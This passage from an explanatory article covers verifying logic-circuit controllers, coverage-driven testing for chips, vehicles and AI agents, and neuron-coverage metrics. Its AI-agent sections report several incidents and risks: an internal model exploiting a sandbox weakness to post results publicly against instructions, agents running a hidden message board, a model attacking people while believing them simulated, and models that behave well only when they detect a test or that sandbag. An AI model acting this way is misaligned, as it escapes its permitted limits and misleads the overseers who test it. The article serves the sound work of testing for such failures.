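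Spacecraft docking was harder, and no tool in the 2025 competition had solved it in its original form. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region than the benchmark's and followed the spacecraft until it docked, for more than 850 steps instead of 40. They certified three controllers, each in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes to five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in 24% of test runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its roughly 689 million cells, less than 0.001%.

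The researchers replaced the benchmark's ordinary network with their own circuits, so this doesn't mean that ReachECO succeeded where the competition's tools failed. It is better evidence that the choice of controller can determine whether a proof is possible. Changing few cells can still require a large patch. The third controller's patch took about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller itself.

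### A car that never crashed but failed its proof

The last experiment used a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, and the controller passed after 42 seconds. The test runs had almost never entered some of the changed cells.

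Kresse and colleagues give two possible explanations. The controller may have had a real fault that was too rare to appear in 1,000 runs. Or the fault may have existed only in the over-approximation, if the car can never reach the states that touched an obstacle.

When a model checker for circuits finds a violation, it returns a run that engineers can replay. A box that overlaps an obstacle provides no such run, so it doesn't show whether the car can crash. Engineers could search for a starting point from which the simulated car crashes, or divide the boxes more finely and see whether the overlap disappears. But a failed search doesn't prove that the car is safe, and finer boxes take longer to compute.

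The repaired car has a proof whether or not the fault was real. The repair may have removed a danger, or it may only have changed harmless decisions so that the car would pass verification. Such changes do little harm in 39 cells, but a coarser analysis of a more complicated car could require many of them, and some might make the car drive worse.

### Which hardware assumptions come back

The controller now meets two of the assumptions behind hardware practice. It is finite, and engineers check the same circuit that runs, which avoids the differences in rounding and software that can undermine proofs about ordinary networks. Engineers can also change one decision and know that the others are unchanged. They still have to prove the closed loop again, as ReachECO does, because a new action can take the car into different cells.

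A trained circuit still lacks the structure that let Intel's engineers divide up their proof, because it is a netlist that nobody wrote RTL for. Engineers can trace which measurements a circuit uses, but that doesn't explain what a particular table is for. On Humanoid, the circuits ignored about 100 of the 376 measurements on average.

The plant remains continuous, so ReachECO must still over-approximate its motion. The systems it repaired had only two or four state variables. A Humanoid circuit with 63 thresholds on each of 376 measurements divides its input space into 64^376 cells, a number with 680 digits. ReachECO has to examine only the cells that the robot might reach, but Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

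People also still have to write the specification. In these experiments, they defined a crash as a gap of zero, gave a formula for the docking speed, and listed the corners of two rectangular obstacles. Training a controller as a logic circuit does not help people define terms that are harder to specify, such as "pedestrian".

### Camera images and language models

Logic circuits trained from scratch have trouble with images. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that logic gate networks could approach a small ordinary network on tiny photographs of up to 100 kinds of object, but fell behind when there were more kinds. They suspect that each output uses too little of the picture. After six layers of two-input gates, an output can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits.

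Converting a trained network works better. Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, replaced an image network's layers one at a time with lookup tables, training each new layer to imitate the old one. Their best circuit classified 95.66% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes, and the version that fits on an FPGA classified 90.04% correctly. On a harder test with 1,000 classes, the best result was 53.69%. The accuracy lost in conversion grew with the number of layers.

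Even an accurate image circuit would not make ReachECO work with a camera. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a policy cell would contain only images that are almost identical. A patch would correct the controller's response to one picture but not to the next frame, which would fall into a different cell. The reachability analysis would also need equations for the camera's images.

Language models lose more performance when converted to logic. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted two small ones in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*. At naming the emotion in a tweet, the circuit made from DistilGPT2 was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the original network and 64.0% for a simple classifier that ignores word order. For a shortened version of BERT, the circuit scored 71.1%, the network 80.0% and the simple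 classifier 63.8%. The circuits kept between a third and a half of the networks' advantage over the simple classifier. They also only choose from a short list of labels, whereas an AI agent has to write commands.

Developers could still use a circuit for part of a system. A large network could estimate the gap to the car ahead from camera images, and a small circuit could set the acceleration. ReachECO could then certify the circuit if engineers supplied a limit on the error in the estimated gap. They would have to justify that limit by testing the large network.

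## Coverage-driven simulation, from chips to vehicles and AI agents

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network that estimates distances from camera images, so its developers have to rely on testing. Chip makers also test most of their logic instead of proving it correct, and they have a systematic way to decide what to test next, called coverage-driven verification. Some vehicle developers have adopted it, and in 2026 one of its originators proposed using it for language model agents.

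### The loop inside a testbench

A testbench is a program that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks its outputs. The engineer Yoav Hollander explains coverage-driven simulation on the blog of Foretellix, a company that sells testing software for self-driving vehicles. In his example, up to a million runs can be used to test an arithmetic unit that receives two 32-bit numbers and a code for adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them.

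Drawing the numbers uniformly at random would waste most of this budget. The chance that a zero turns up at least once is about 1 in 2,100. Suppose also that the unit multiplies two numbers below 64 by looking up the answer in a table, and uses slower logic for all other multiplications. Only about one random pair in 4.5 × 10^15 has both numbers below 64, so the tests would almost certainly never reach the table.

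Engineers therefore work in a loop:

1. They list coverage bins, such as "one number is zero", "both numbers are below 64" and "one number is exactly 63, 64 or 65", where an off-by-one error would show.
2. They write constraints that define the legal inputs and favour the interesting ones. For example, a tenth of all multiplications might use two numbers below 64.
3. A generator draws random inputs within these constraints, and a simulator runs the design on them.
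4. A checker compares each result with a reference model.
5. The testbench records which bins each run reached.
6. The engineers look at the bins that are still empty, work out why, and go back to step 2 with new constraints. If they found a bug, they may add new bins too.

With the constraint in step 2, about 25,000 of the million runs use the table. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so each gets about six visits on average, but about nine probably get none. The Pentium's bug came from five wrong table entries, so a careful team would give each entry its own bin.

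Some bins are hard to fill because engineers control only the inputs. Suppose a router has a control unit with five states and a buffer that may or may not be full, and the engineers suspect that the two interact. They define a cross, which is a set of ten bins, one for each combination. No input sets the buffer to "full", so they have to speed up incoming traffic, hold back outgoing traffic and hope the buffer is full at some point in each of the five states.

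A tool can help by saving the simulation when it gets close to a rare event and restarting from that point. If the event needs two unlikely steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, ordinary random simulation reaches it about once in a million runs. A tool that saves the state after the first step needs about 2,000 runs. Hollander warns that many people have built tools to fill bins automatically, but few have come into wide use.

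### Code coverage, functional coverage and the checker

Code coverage is the share of a design's code that the tests have executed. Tools measure it automatically, and a line that never ran is a clear sign of a missing test. But as Hollander points out, a design can reach 100% even if somebody forgot to implement half of it, because code coverage only measures code that exists.

If the designer of a divider forgot about requests that arrive while it is busy, the first few tests might still run every existing line, giving 100% line coverage. In functional coverage, the bin "request while busy" stays empty until somebody writes a test for it, and that test exposes the bug. If nobody listed the situation, both line coverage and functional coverage can reach 100% with the bug still there.

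Code coverage means almost nothing for a neural network, because every input runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition. Researchers have instead tried counting which of the network's units become active, a measure called neuron coverage. Functional coverage is easier to apply because it records which situations were tested rather than which code ran.

Neither measure records whether the design worked, so the coverage figures would be the same with the checker switched off. Foretellix notes that people who test self-driving vehicles often confuse "Did this scenario happen" with "Did the AV perform well in this scenario". If a team reports 95% coverage, we know how many of the listed situations arose, but not in how many of them the car behaved properly.

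One visit to a bin is rarely enough. If a design fails in 1% of the runs that fall into a bin, a single visit has a 1% chance of finding the fault, while 300 visits have a 95% chance. Each visit needs new random values, since repeating the same run adds nothing.

### How many bins, and how many runs

A test plan for a self-driving car might list four types of weather, five types of road, six manoeuvres and five speed bands. Crossing them gives 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 600 bins. A generator that works through the list needs 600 runs to visit each bin once. If it picks all four values uniformly at random, it needs about 4,200 runs on average, because more and more of them land in bins that are already full:

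600 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/600) ≈ 4,185

Filling the first 300 bins takes about 415 runs, and filling the last ten takes about 1,760. Many more runs are needed if conditions occur as often as they do in reality. If it snows in only 1% of the runs, filling the 150 snow bins takes about 84,000 runs. Engineers therefore often begin with random runs, which fill most bins quickly, and then write constraints for the rest.

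Coverage can fall when testing improves. Suppose 540 of the 600 bins are full, which is 90%. After an accident in fog, the team adds fog as a fifth type of weather. There are now 750 bins, so coverage drops to 72%.

Covering every combination of values soon becomes impractical. Ten dimensions with five values each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Engineers often settle for covering every pair of values from different dimensions. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 pairwise bins. Each run fills 45 bins, one for each pair of dimensions, and after 200 random runs the expected number of empty bins is about 0.3.

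After 200 random runs, a situation that depends on two particular values, such as ice on a bridge, has almost certainly come up. But the runs still have a 73% chance of missing a fault that depends on four, such as ice on a bridge at night behind a lorry, even though pairwise coverage is complete or nearly so.

### From the "e" language to OpenSCENARIO

Hollander led the creation of three verification standards for chips and vehicles, according to a biographical note to a post by Hollander (2025). The oldest, a language called "e", lets chip engineers write constraints, checkers and coverage bins together. The constraints and bins for the arithmetic unit would take 20 to 30 lines. The second standard, PSS, describes chip tests in terms of how people will use the chips. The third, OpenSCENARIO DSL, describes traffic. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, publishes it.

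In OpenSCENARIO DSL, an engineer can write that another car overtakes the car under test and then cuts in 5 to 30 metres ahead of it. A tool picks the exact distance, the speeds and the place on the map, so one description can produce thousands of different runs. The engineer can also define bins for the actual distance, which may differ from the one the tool picked because the car under test might brake early.

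At a workshop on OpenSCENARIO, Hollander found that some people wanted scenarios for thorough verification and others wanted them for regulation. Regulators need tests that give comparable results across manufacturers, but verification teams need to keep varying their tests because developers can tune a car to a fixed list of tests.

Hollander, who works for a company that sells tools for coverage-driven verification, says that vehicle developers use the method heavily, but he gives no figures. Kerstin Eder's group at the University of Bristol, which had already applied the method to a robot that hands objects to people, has run independent experiments. The group uses two measures that extend functional coverage to moving traffic. Scenario coverage is the share of listed event sequences, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and then crossing, that the tests have included. Situation coverage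 is the share of possible configurations, such as who stood where when the run began, that the vehicle has faced. Rob Alexander and colleagues at the University of York proposed situation coverage in 2015.

### Pedestrians who step out on purpose

Most random traffic is uneventful. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) programmed simulated pedestrians to respond to the car so that useful encounters would happen more often.

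The car drives at 9 metres per second along a straight road 99 metres long. The requirement is that it must avoid a pedestrian who enters its path early enough for it to do so. It needs 12 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who steps out closer than that makes the test useless. A run succeeds if a pedestrian enters a zone that begins 12 metres ahead of the car and is 9 metres long. The researchers ran each kind of pedestrian 1,000 times. These are the results with three pedestrians on the road:

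| Pedestrians' behaviour | Successful runs | Computing time for the pedestrians | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Only the nearest crosses when the car is near | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 235 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that directed pedestrians produce twice as many effective tests as random ones, which holds for pedestrians who wander without constraints. But a chip team would constrain the randomness, so pedestrians who keep to the pavement until they cross are a closer match. The best directed pedestrians produced about 1.5 times as many successful runs as these, so a team that wanted 100 useful tests would need about 117 runs instead of 179. The directed pedestrians also took more than four times as much computing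 time, though this hardly matters if simulating the car and its sensors takes far longer.

The car in this experiment never brakes or turns. The researchers deliberately left out whether it would have passed, so their percentages measure only how often the situation arose.

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, used a similar road and added two kinds of pedestrian. One learned by reinforcement learning when to cross. The other planned ahead, trying to get close to the car without spending long in the road or changing direction often. Each kind had 500 runs with one pedestrian and 500 with five:

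| Pedestrians' behaviour | Successful runs, one pedestrian | Successful runs, five pedestrians | Computing time, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 8 ms |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 8 ms |
| Cross when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% | 10 ms |
| Only one crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 34.0% | 11 ms |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 13 ms |
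| Planning ahead | 14.1% | 37.0% | 25 ms |

The pedestrians who planned ahead scored highest for natural behaviour, on a measure that penalised time spent in the road. Scenario coverage provided no information beyond what situation coverage already provided.

The situation coverage results show the risk of treating coverage as a target. Random pedestrians produced the fewest useful tests of the six test generators, yet they scored very high on situation coverage, and highest of all in tests with one pedestrian. They wandered into many different positions, most of which posed no challenge to the car. The simulator also ended each run as soon as a pedestrian entered the zone, so pedestrians that were good at creating useful tests had less time to create new situations.

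The success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Runs with three random pedestrians succeeded 42.7% of the time in the 2019 experiment, but runs with five succeeded only 22.8% of the time in 2025. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### A coverage map for AI agents

In 2026, Hollander proposed using the same loop to train and test language models. His proposal, Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, starts from a result published by Anthropic. Training Claude on documents about its principles, and on stories about AI characters under pressure, had cut misbehaviour in tests to less than a third, while showing it examples of good behaviour had barely helped. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't write a story for every scenario, so Hollander suggests choosing the stories and tests from an explicit list of bins, which he calls a coverage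 map.

Hollander's main example is an AI chief executive, an agent trained over long simulations of running a business. It is a hard case because the job rewards behaviour close to deception, such as withholding information from competitors. The map might have these dimensions:

- the type of temptation, such as self-preservation, reputation or profit
- what the agent knows
- complicating factors
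- the agent's role
- how serious the consequences are
- which of the developer's written principles is at stake

The team would cross two dimensions at a time and choose the others at random. Hollander illustrates the resulting report with three bins. The figures are invented, not test results:

| Agent's role | Temptation | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
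| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |

Coverage in this table is the number of runs compared with the number planned. The chief executive has the lowest failure rate but the least evidence for it. If the plan was 1,000 runs per bin, its rate comes from one failure in about 230 runs, while the researcher's comes from about 49 failures in 950. The team should therefore test the chief executive more and retrain the researcher.

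The developers would train the model on a few stories for each bin, test every bin, and add stories in and around the bins where the model fails. After a long period of reinforcement learning, they would test every bin again, because that training may have undone some of the good behaviour. If further training couldn't repair the damage, they would return to an earlier copy of the model, fix the weak bins there and repeat the reinforcement learning. Hollander acknowledges in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. Hollander thinks the new part is using an explicit map, so that one failure can lead to a group of tests and the team keeps track of what nobody has checked.

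Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) shows how a cross can expose a fault. Suppose a medical AI learns from records in which doctors were present mainly for severe cases. It may learn to be careful when a doctor is watching instead of when the patient is seriously ill, since both rules fit those records. If the team crosses severity with supervision, the bin for severe cases without a doctor is almost empty, and running tests to fill it shows which rule the model follows.

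The same post sorts misbehaviour into six types, ranging from a reward that doesn't capture the intended goal to a model with a hidden aim that adapts its behaviour to the people testing it. Hollander argues that all of them except strategic deception overlap with ordinary bugs, and that fixing these would make evidence about deception easier to interpret.

One reader of the original proposal objected that developers who try to give a model good character have little use for coverage, since chief executives don't become more ethical with experience. Hollander replied that the tests show where the character training worked and where it failed, rather than making the model more ethical. "Be of good character" doesn't mention price-fixing, so a developer who relies on character has more situations to explore.

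This reply is a good argument for testing, but not for any particular map. Hollander calls it an argument by analogy and "not a result" in a note to the Foretellix proposal.

### The rule with no tests

A second post, Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* (2026), applies the idea to an incident at OpenAI. According to the post, OpenAI had told an internal model to post the results of a task only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but the task's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the task's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that confined it, then posted the results publicly.

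OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, cover this conflict, and OpenAI has published tests linked to individual clauses. Hollander counted 47 test prompts for the general clause on whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause that decides this case, which is about users who implicitly delegate authority to other material. The two clauses about asking for confirmation before an irreversible action also have no test prompts.

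This count is the most concrete evidence in Hollander's posts because it shows a gap in a real set of tests. But the count covers only the public tests, and OpenAI says it uses internal tests to measure agents' behaviour.

To improve the test, Hollander would vary where an instruction comes from, what kind of conflict it creates, when the conflict arises, and whether the action is reversible. Three sources (the user, the delegated task and untrusted material), three stages (early, middle and late) and two kinds of action (reversible and irreversible) make 18 bins, before counting the kinds of conflict. The team would also record how the model got around a restriction and whether it mentioned doing so. Testers can measure these outcomes but not set them directly, as with the full buffer in the router.

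### Safety and security

Hollander thinks coverage works better for safety than for security. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000. If situations arise by chance, a company can estimate that rate and try to reduce it. But an attacker who finds the situation can create it repeatedly, so the average rate no longer measures the risk.

Hollander sees training a mostly well-behaved model to cope with unusual pressures as similar to safety work. Defending against a model that already pursues its own aims is more like security work, because the model may look for gaps in the tests. Coverage-driven testing can still help there, but a low measured failure rate is much weaker evidence than it is for a mostly well-behaved model.

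### Missing dimensions, false sensors and doubtful passes

Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written down that a robot can be unsafe while doing nothing. Coverage is measured only over the bins someone has defined, so more runs over the listed manoeuvres would not have shown that this case was missing.

Hollander replies that testers should keep adding to the map. They can search accident records for ideas, or court cases about price-fixing if they are testing an AI chief executive. After each failure, they should also add a dimension rather than a single test. When OpenAI's agents were found to have been running a hidden message board for months, Hollander proposed adding a dimension for the ways agents can communicate. That would help with later incidents of this kind, but Hollander proposed it only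 after somebody had noticed the first one.

For a general agent, the list of dimensions may be endless, because every kind of business adds its own dimensions. Hollander calls this perhaps the hardest problem. The suggested remedies are to build a separate map for each kind of business or to organise one map by types of harm, but neither has been shown to work.

A full bin is also weak evidence if the simulator is wrong. In the hallway experiment described earlier, real surfaces reflected laser beams away and the car drove into walls. A simulator without reflections could fill the bin "turn at a corner" thousands of times and never produce that crash. Chip teams reduce this risk by covering the same bins on different platforms, such as a simulator and hardware. Vehicle developers can do the same on a test track, though only for a small share of their bins. Hollander also recommends recording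 which bins a system enters after deployment, and stopping the deployment if those bins differ greatly from what the team expected.

A checker for a divider only compares two numbers, but a checker for an AI chief executive may have to judge whether the agent hid too much from its board. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 runs it raises 278 alarms, of which 80 are real. Hollander replies that vehicle testers face the same problem, that good tools for sorting alarms help, and that writing the checks forces people to spell out what they want. If another language model does the checking, Hollander advises choosing one from a different family, since related models may overlook the same faults.

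A network can respond differently to inputs in the same bin. The bin "both numbers below 64" makes sense for the arithmetic unit because one table handles all of those multiplications. There is no such reason to group a network's inputs together, and an invisibly small change to an image can alter the network's answer. If a fault affects one in 10,000 of the inputs in a bin, 1,000 random tests from that bin have a 90% chance of missing it. Hollander recommends generating many variations of a known failure to see how far the fault extends, but this doesn't help testers find the first failure.

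### Models that recognise a test

A divider receives the same bits in a simulator as in a finished computer, so its inputs don't indicate whether it is being tested. A language model may detect that a company's files look artificial or that a task resembles a known benchmark. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, simulation can fill every bin without a single failure, and the results still won't predict how the model behaves in real use. Whether the model is in a test or in real use is, in effect, another coverage dimension, and simulation can cover only the test value.

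Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an Anthropic model that had attacked real people during a test often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Hollander's first reply is to vary the details that might reveal to a model that it is being tested, such as the timing of prompts and the configuration of the computer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) provides some evidence that realistic tests are possible. It describes simulated agent runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data, though it lists the range of scenarios covered as a limitation. Hollander expects that testers will have to keep improving their simulations as models get better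 at spotting them.

Varying the details does not stop a model from deliberately appearing less capable than it is, because doing so may benefit the model in real use as well as in tests. Hollander suggests measuring ability and good behaviour on the same map, so that an unexplained drop in ability stands out. Testers could also examine copies of the model saved earlier in training. Hollander expects a model to learn strategic deception gradually, so an earlier copy might show a small difference between its behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic ones.

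Hollander concedes that a sufficiently capable model that had already learned to deceive its testers could in theory defeat any method of oversight, including this one, but argues that coverage-driven tests would still catch many cruder ways of gaming a specification. For such models, Hollander recommends adding monitoring and containment, and using coverage-driven tests to look for weaknesses in the monitors.

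## Coverage measured inside a neural network

Functional coverage has bins only for the situations that somebody listed. Code coverage doesn't need a list, because its bins are the program's lines and conditional branches. If no test has run the branch that handles a failed sensor, the engineer knows to write a test in which the sensor fails. A neural network runs all of its code on every input, so code coverage can't reveal missing tests. Testers therefore looked for similar guidance in the values inside the network.

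### Counting active units

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated. A unit counts as active if its output is above a threshold, often 0.

Suppose a small cruise controller has four hidden units. The gap to the car ahead is d metres, and the closing speed is v metres per second, which is negative when the cars are moving apart:

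- A = ReLU(v)
- B = ReLU(−v)
- C = ReLU(20 − d)
- D = ReLU(2v − d)

The controller brakes at D metres per second squared, up to a limit of 5. Three tests are enough to activate every unit:

| Test | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | A | B | C | D | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 100% |

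The controller behaves safely in all three tests, but it has a serious fault. With a gap of 41 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop closing, so it must brake fully at once. Since 2v − d is −1, the controller doesn't brake. It starts braking a moment later, too gently, and the cars collide. Neuron coverage doesn't reveal that this test is missing, because the test activates only A, which test 1 already activated.

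The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the same three tests would cover only A and C, or 50%. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of one image classifier on its standard test images. Coverage fell from 99% to 14% when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

Later variants measure how strongly a unit responds. For multisection coverage, testers record the range of each unit's output on the training data, divide that range into k equal sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. If A ranged from 0 to 20 in training and k is 5, the three tests reach two of its five sections. The missed crash lies in the highest section, so this measure would at least have shown that section as untested.

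Boundary coverage counts the two regions outside a neuron's training range, one above and one below. A closing speed of 25 would cover A's upper region, but no test can cover the lower one, because a ReLU never outputs less than 0. A stricter variant, strong activation coverage, counts only the upper regions. Usman and colleagues found that standard test sets covered 0.6% to 5.6% of the boundary regions in five networks, which they took as a sign that the test data closely resembled the training data.

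### MC/DC for a program and for a network

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter form of code coverage, which aviation guidance applies to the most critical aircraft software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if the gap is below 10 metres and the cars are getting closer. Three tests are enough:

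| Test | Gap below 10 m | Getting closer | Program brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, and tests 1 and 3 only in the second. Two tests, one where both conditions hold and one where neither does, would also produce both outcomes, but the program would still pass them if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Test 2 would expose that mistake, because the faulty program would brake.

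Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this to neurons in adjacent layers. They treat each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. In their main version, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of units if three things are true:

- The earlier unit is active for one input and inactive for the other.
- Every other unit in its layer stays active or stays inactive.
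- The later unit also switches.

Suppose the cruise controller has a unit E = ReLU(A + D − 10) in its next layer. At a gap of 30 metres, raising the closing speed from 5 to 16 metres per second switches D and E on, while A stays active and B and C stay inactive. The two inputs therefore cover the pair D and E. But A rose from 5 to 16, which would have switched E on even if D had stayed at 0. The other condition in the program stays the same between two tests, but the other units in the network only have to stay on the same side of zero, so the test may not show what the earlier unit does by itself.

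Sun and colleagues also defined three versions that count large changes in value as well as switches. They generated tests for ten small networks that read handwritten digits, and reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial input, an image altered slightly so that the network misreads it. They counted these inputs as bugs.

### Does more coverage mean more faults found?

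The early evidence, from 2018 to 2020, was mostly discouraging. High neuron coverage was very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which about 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%. In Sekhon's own tests, two inputs were enough for one small digit-recognition network, and many more errors were found after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage does not always rise this quickly, since ten random inputs reached an average of only 30.5% across three such networks.

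Full coverage is harder to reach with the finer measures, but that doesn't make them better at finding faults. Their inventors had usually supported them by adding adversarial inputs to a test set and showing that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that adding any inputs would raise coverage. They started with 5,000 photographs that gave an image network 58.5% multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs raised it to 64.5%.

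They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine networks, they made 500 sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and checked whether the sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if ranking the sets by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by number of adversarial inputs, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five.

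Sign-sign coverage took too long to compute for the full study, so the researchers tried it on one network, VGG-16, with one kind of attack and 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54).

### What counts as a fault

These correlations matter only if adversarial inputs are a good stand-in for faults. Adversarial inputs are convenient because nobody has to label them. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change, so any other answer is wrong. But somebody has to construct these inputs, and a car's camera may never produce one by chance.

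A more serious problem is that many failing inputs can come from the same fault. Suppose one test set contains 100 failures all caused by glare, and another contains 10 failures with ten different causes. Engineers would learn more from the second set, so a good coverage measure should score it higher. But that would count against the measure in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, because they ranked sets by the share of adversarial or failing inputs. They acknowledge that they did not sort failures into distinct bugs, which would take a lot of manual work. The −0.54 is therefore weaker evidence against sign-sign coverage than it seems, though it is not evidence in its favour.

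Chen and colleagues also used test sets made only of ordinary inputs, where the failures were the network's natural mistakes. No measure had even a moderate correlation with the share of failures. But random sets from the same source all contain about the same share of mistakes, so this comparison was very unlikely to reveal a correlation.

Code coverage is not a strong predictor of faults either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs that found a low to moderate correlation once the number of tests was held constant. Programmers still use coverage because they can see from an untested line which test is missing. Internal coverage would be worth having if it helped people find missing tests for networks in the same way.

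### A unit has no stated purpose

In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue that neurons can't be treated like program conditions when measuring coverage. A programmer writes each condition to describe a situation, such as a gap below 10 metres, so testing both outcomes also tests two kinds of situation. Nobody can decide in advance what a neuron will mean, so engineers can only study it after training and guess.

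This problem doesn't show up in the four-unit controller because its units have formulas that a person can read. If no test had activated D, an engineer would know that the tests never put the cars less than two seconds apart. In a trained network, the engineer might learn that unit 417 has never been active. No requirement mentions unit 417, so the engineer doesn't know what input to try or what the right output would be. The unit may even be redundant, in which case activating it would raise the coverage figure without testing anything in the specification.

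Cheng and colleagues add that applying MC/DC directly to a network's code is either trivial or intractable. It is trivial for tanh, a smooth function that some networks use instead of ReLU, because tanh has no branches to cover. Each ReLU is a branch, and finding an input that switches a particular one can be as hard as proving a property of the network.

### What the defenders say

Defenders reply that a coverage measure can be useful without corresponding to requirements. Testers can use it to generate inputs unlike the ones they already have, as Sun and colleagues did, or to compare test sets. Usman and colleagues divided each unit's output range into ten sections and found that the tests for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway reached 62% of the sections, compared with at least 85% for four image classifiers. They suspect that the runway images, which came from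 a simulator, were not varied enough. The lower figure is a helpful warning, but it doesn't show which images are missing.

The defenders also argue that internal values can reveal unfamiliar inputs. Surprise coverage measures how much a network's internal response to each test differs from its responses to the training data, and counts how many levels of difference the tests include. Chen and colleagues found that one version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine networks. But when they lowered its upper limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for one network and attack went from 0.68 to −0.86.

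*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) applies coverage measurement to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. A classifier that used the model's internal activity could tell jailbreaks from normal prompts with 93.6% accuracy. Such a classifier would be more useful for choosing which conversations to review than for blocking prompts automatically. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt and one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, it raises about 68 false alarms for every jailbreak it catches.

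### Evaluations from 2026

Newer studies support the defenders' view that coverage reflects the variety of test inputs, but not that it helps find faults. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coverage measures on five language models, from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Coverage rose with the variety of the test inputs in 26 of 33 combinations, and with the number of categories they came from in 30. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The error-causing inputs raised coverage mainly because they were new, and the errors themselves made little difference.

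Using coverage to guide test generation helped slightly. Ren and colleagues give the increase in adversarial inputs as 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. Either gain is small for a method that has to record a large model's internal values on every test, and they advise testers to weigh it against the extra computation.

A leading newer measure, NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the units' outputs spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can't serve as a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower its score. For example, if two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

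NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues still think NLC could guide automatic test generation.

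### Coverage of features that people can interpret

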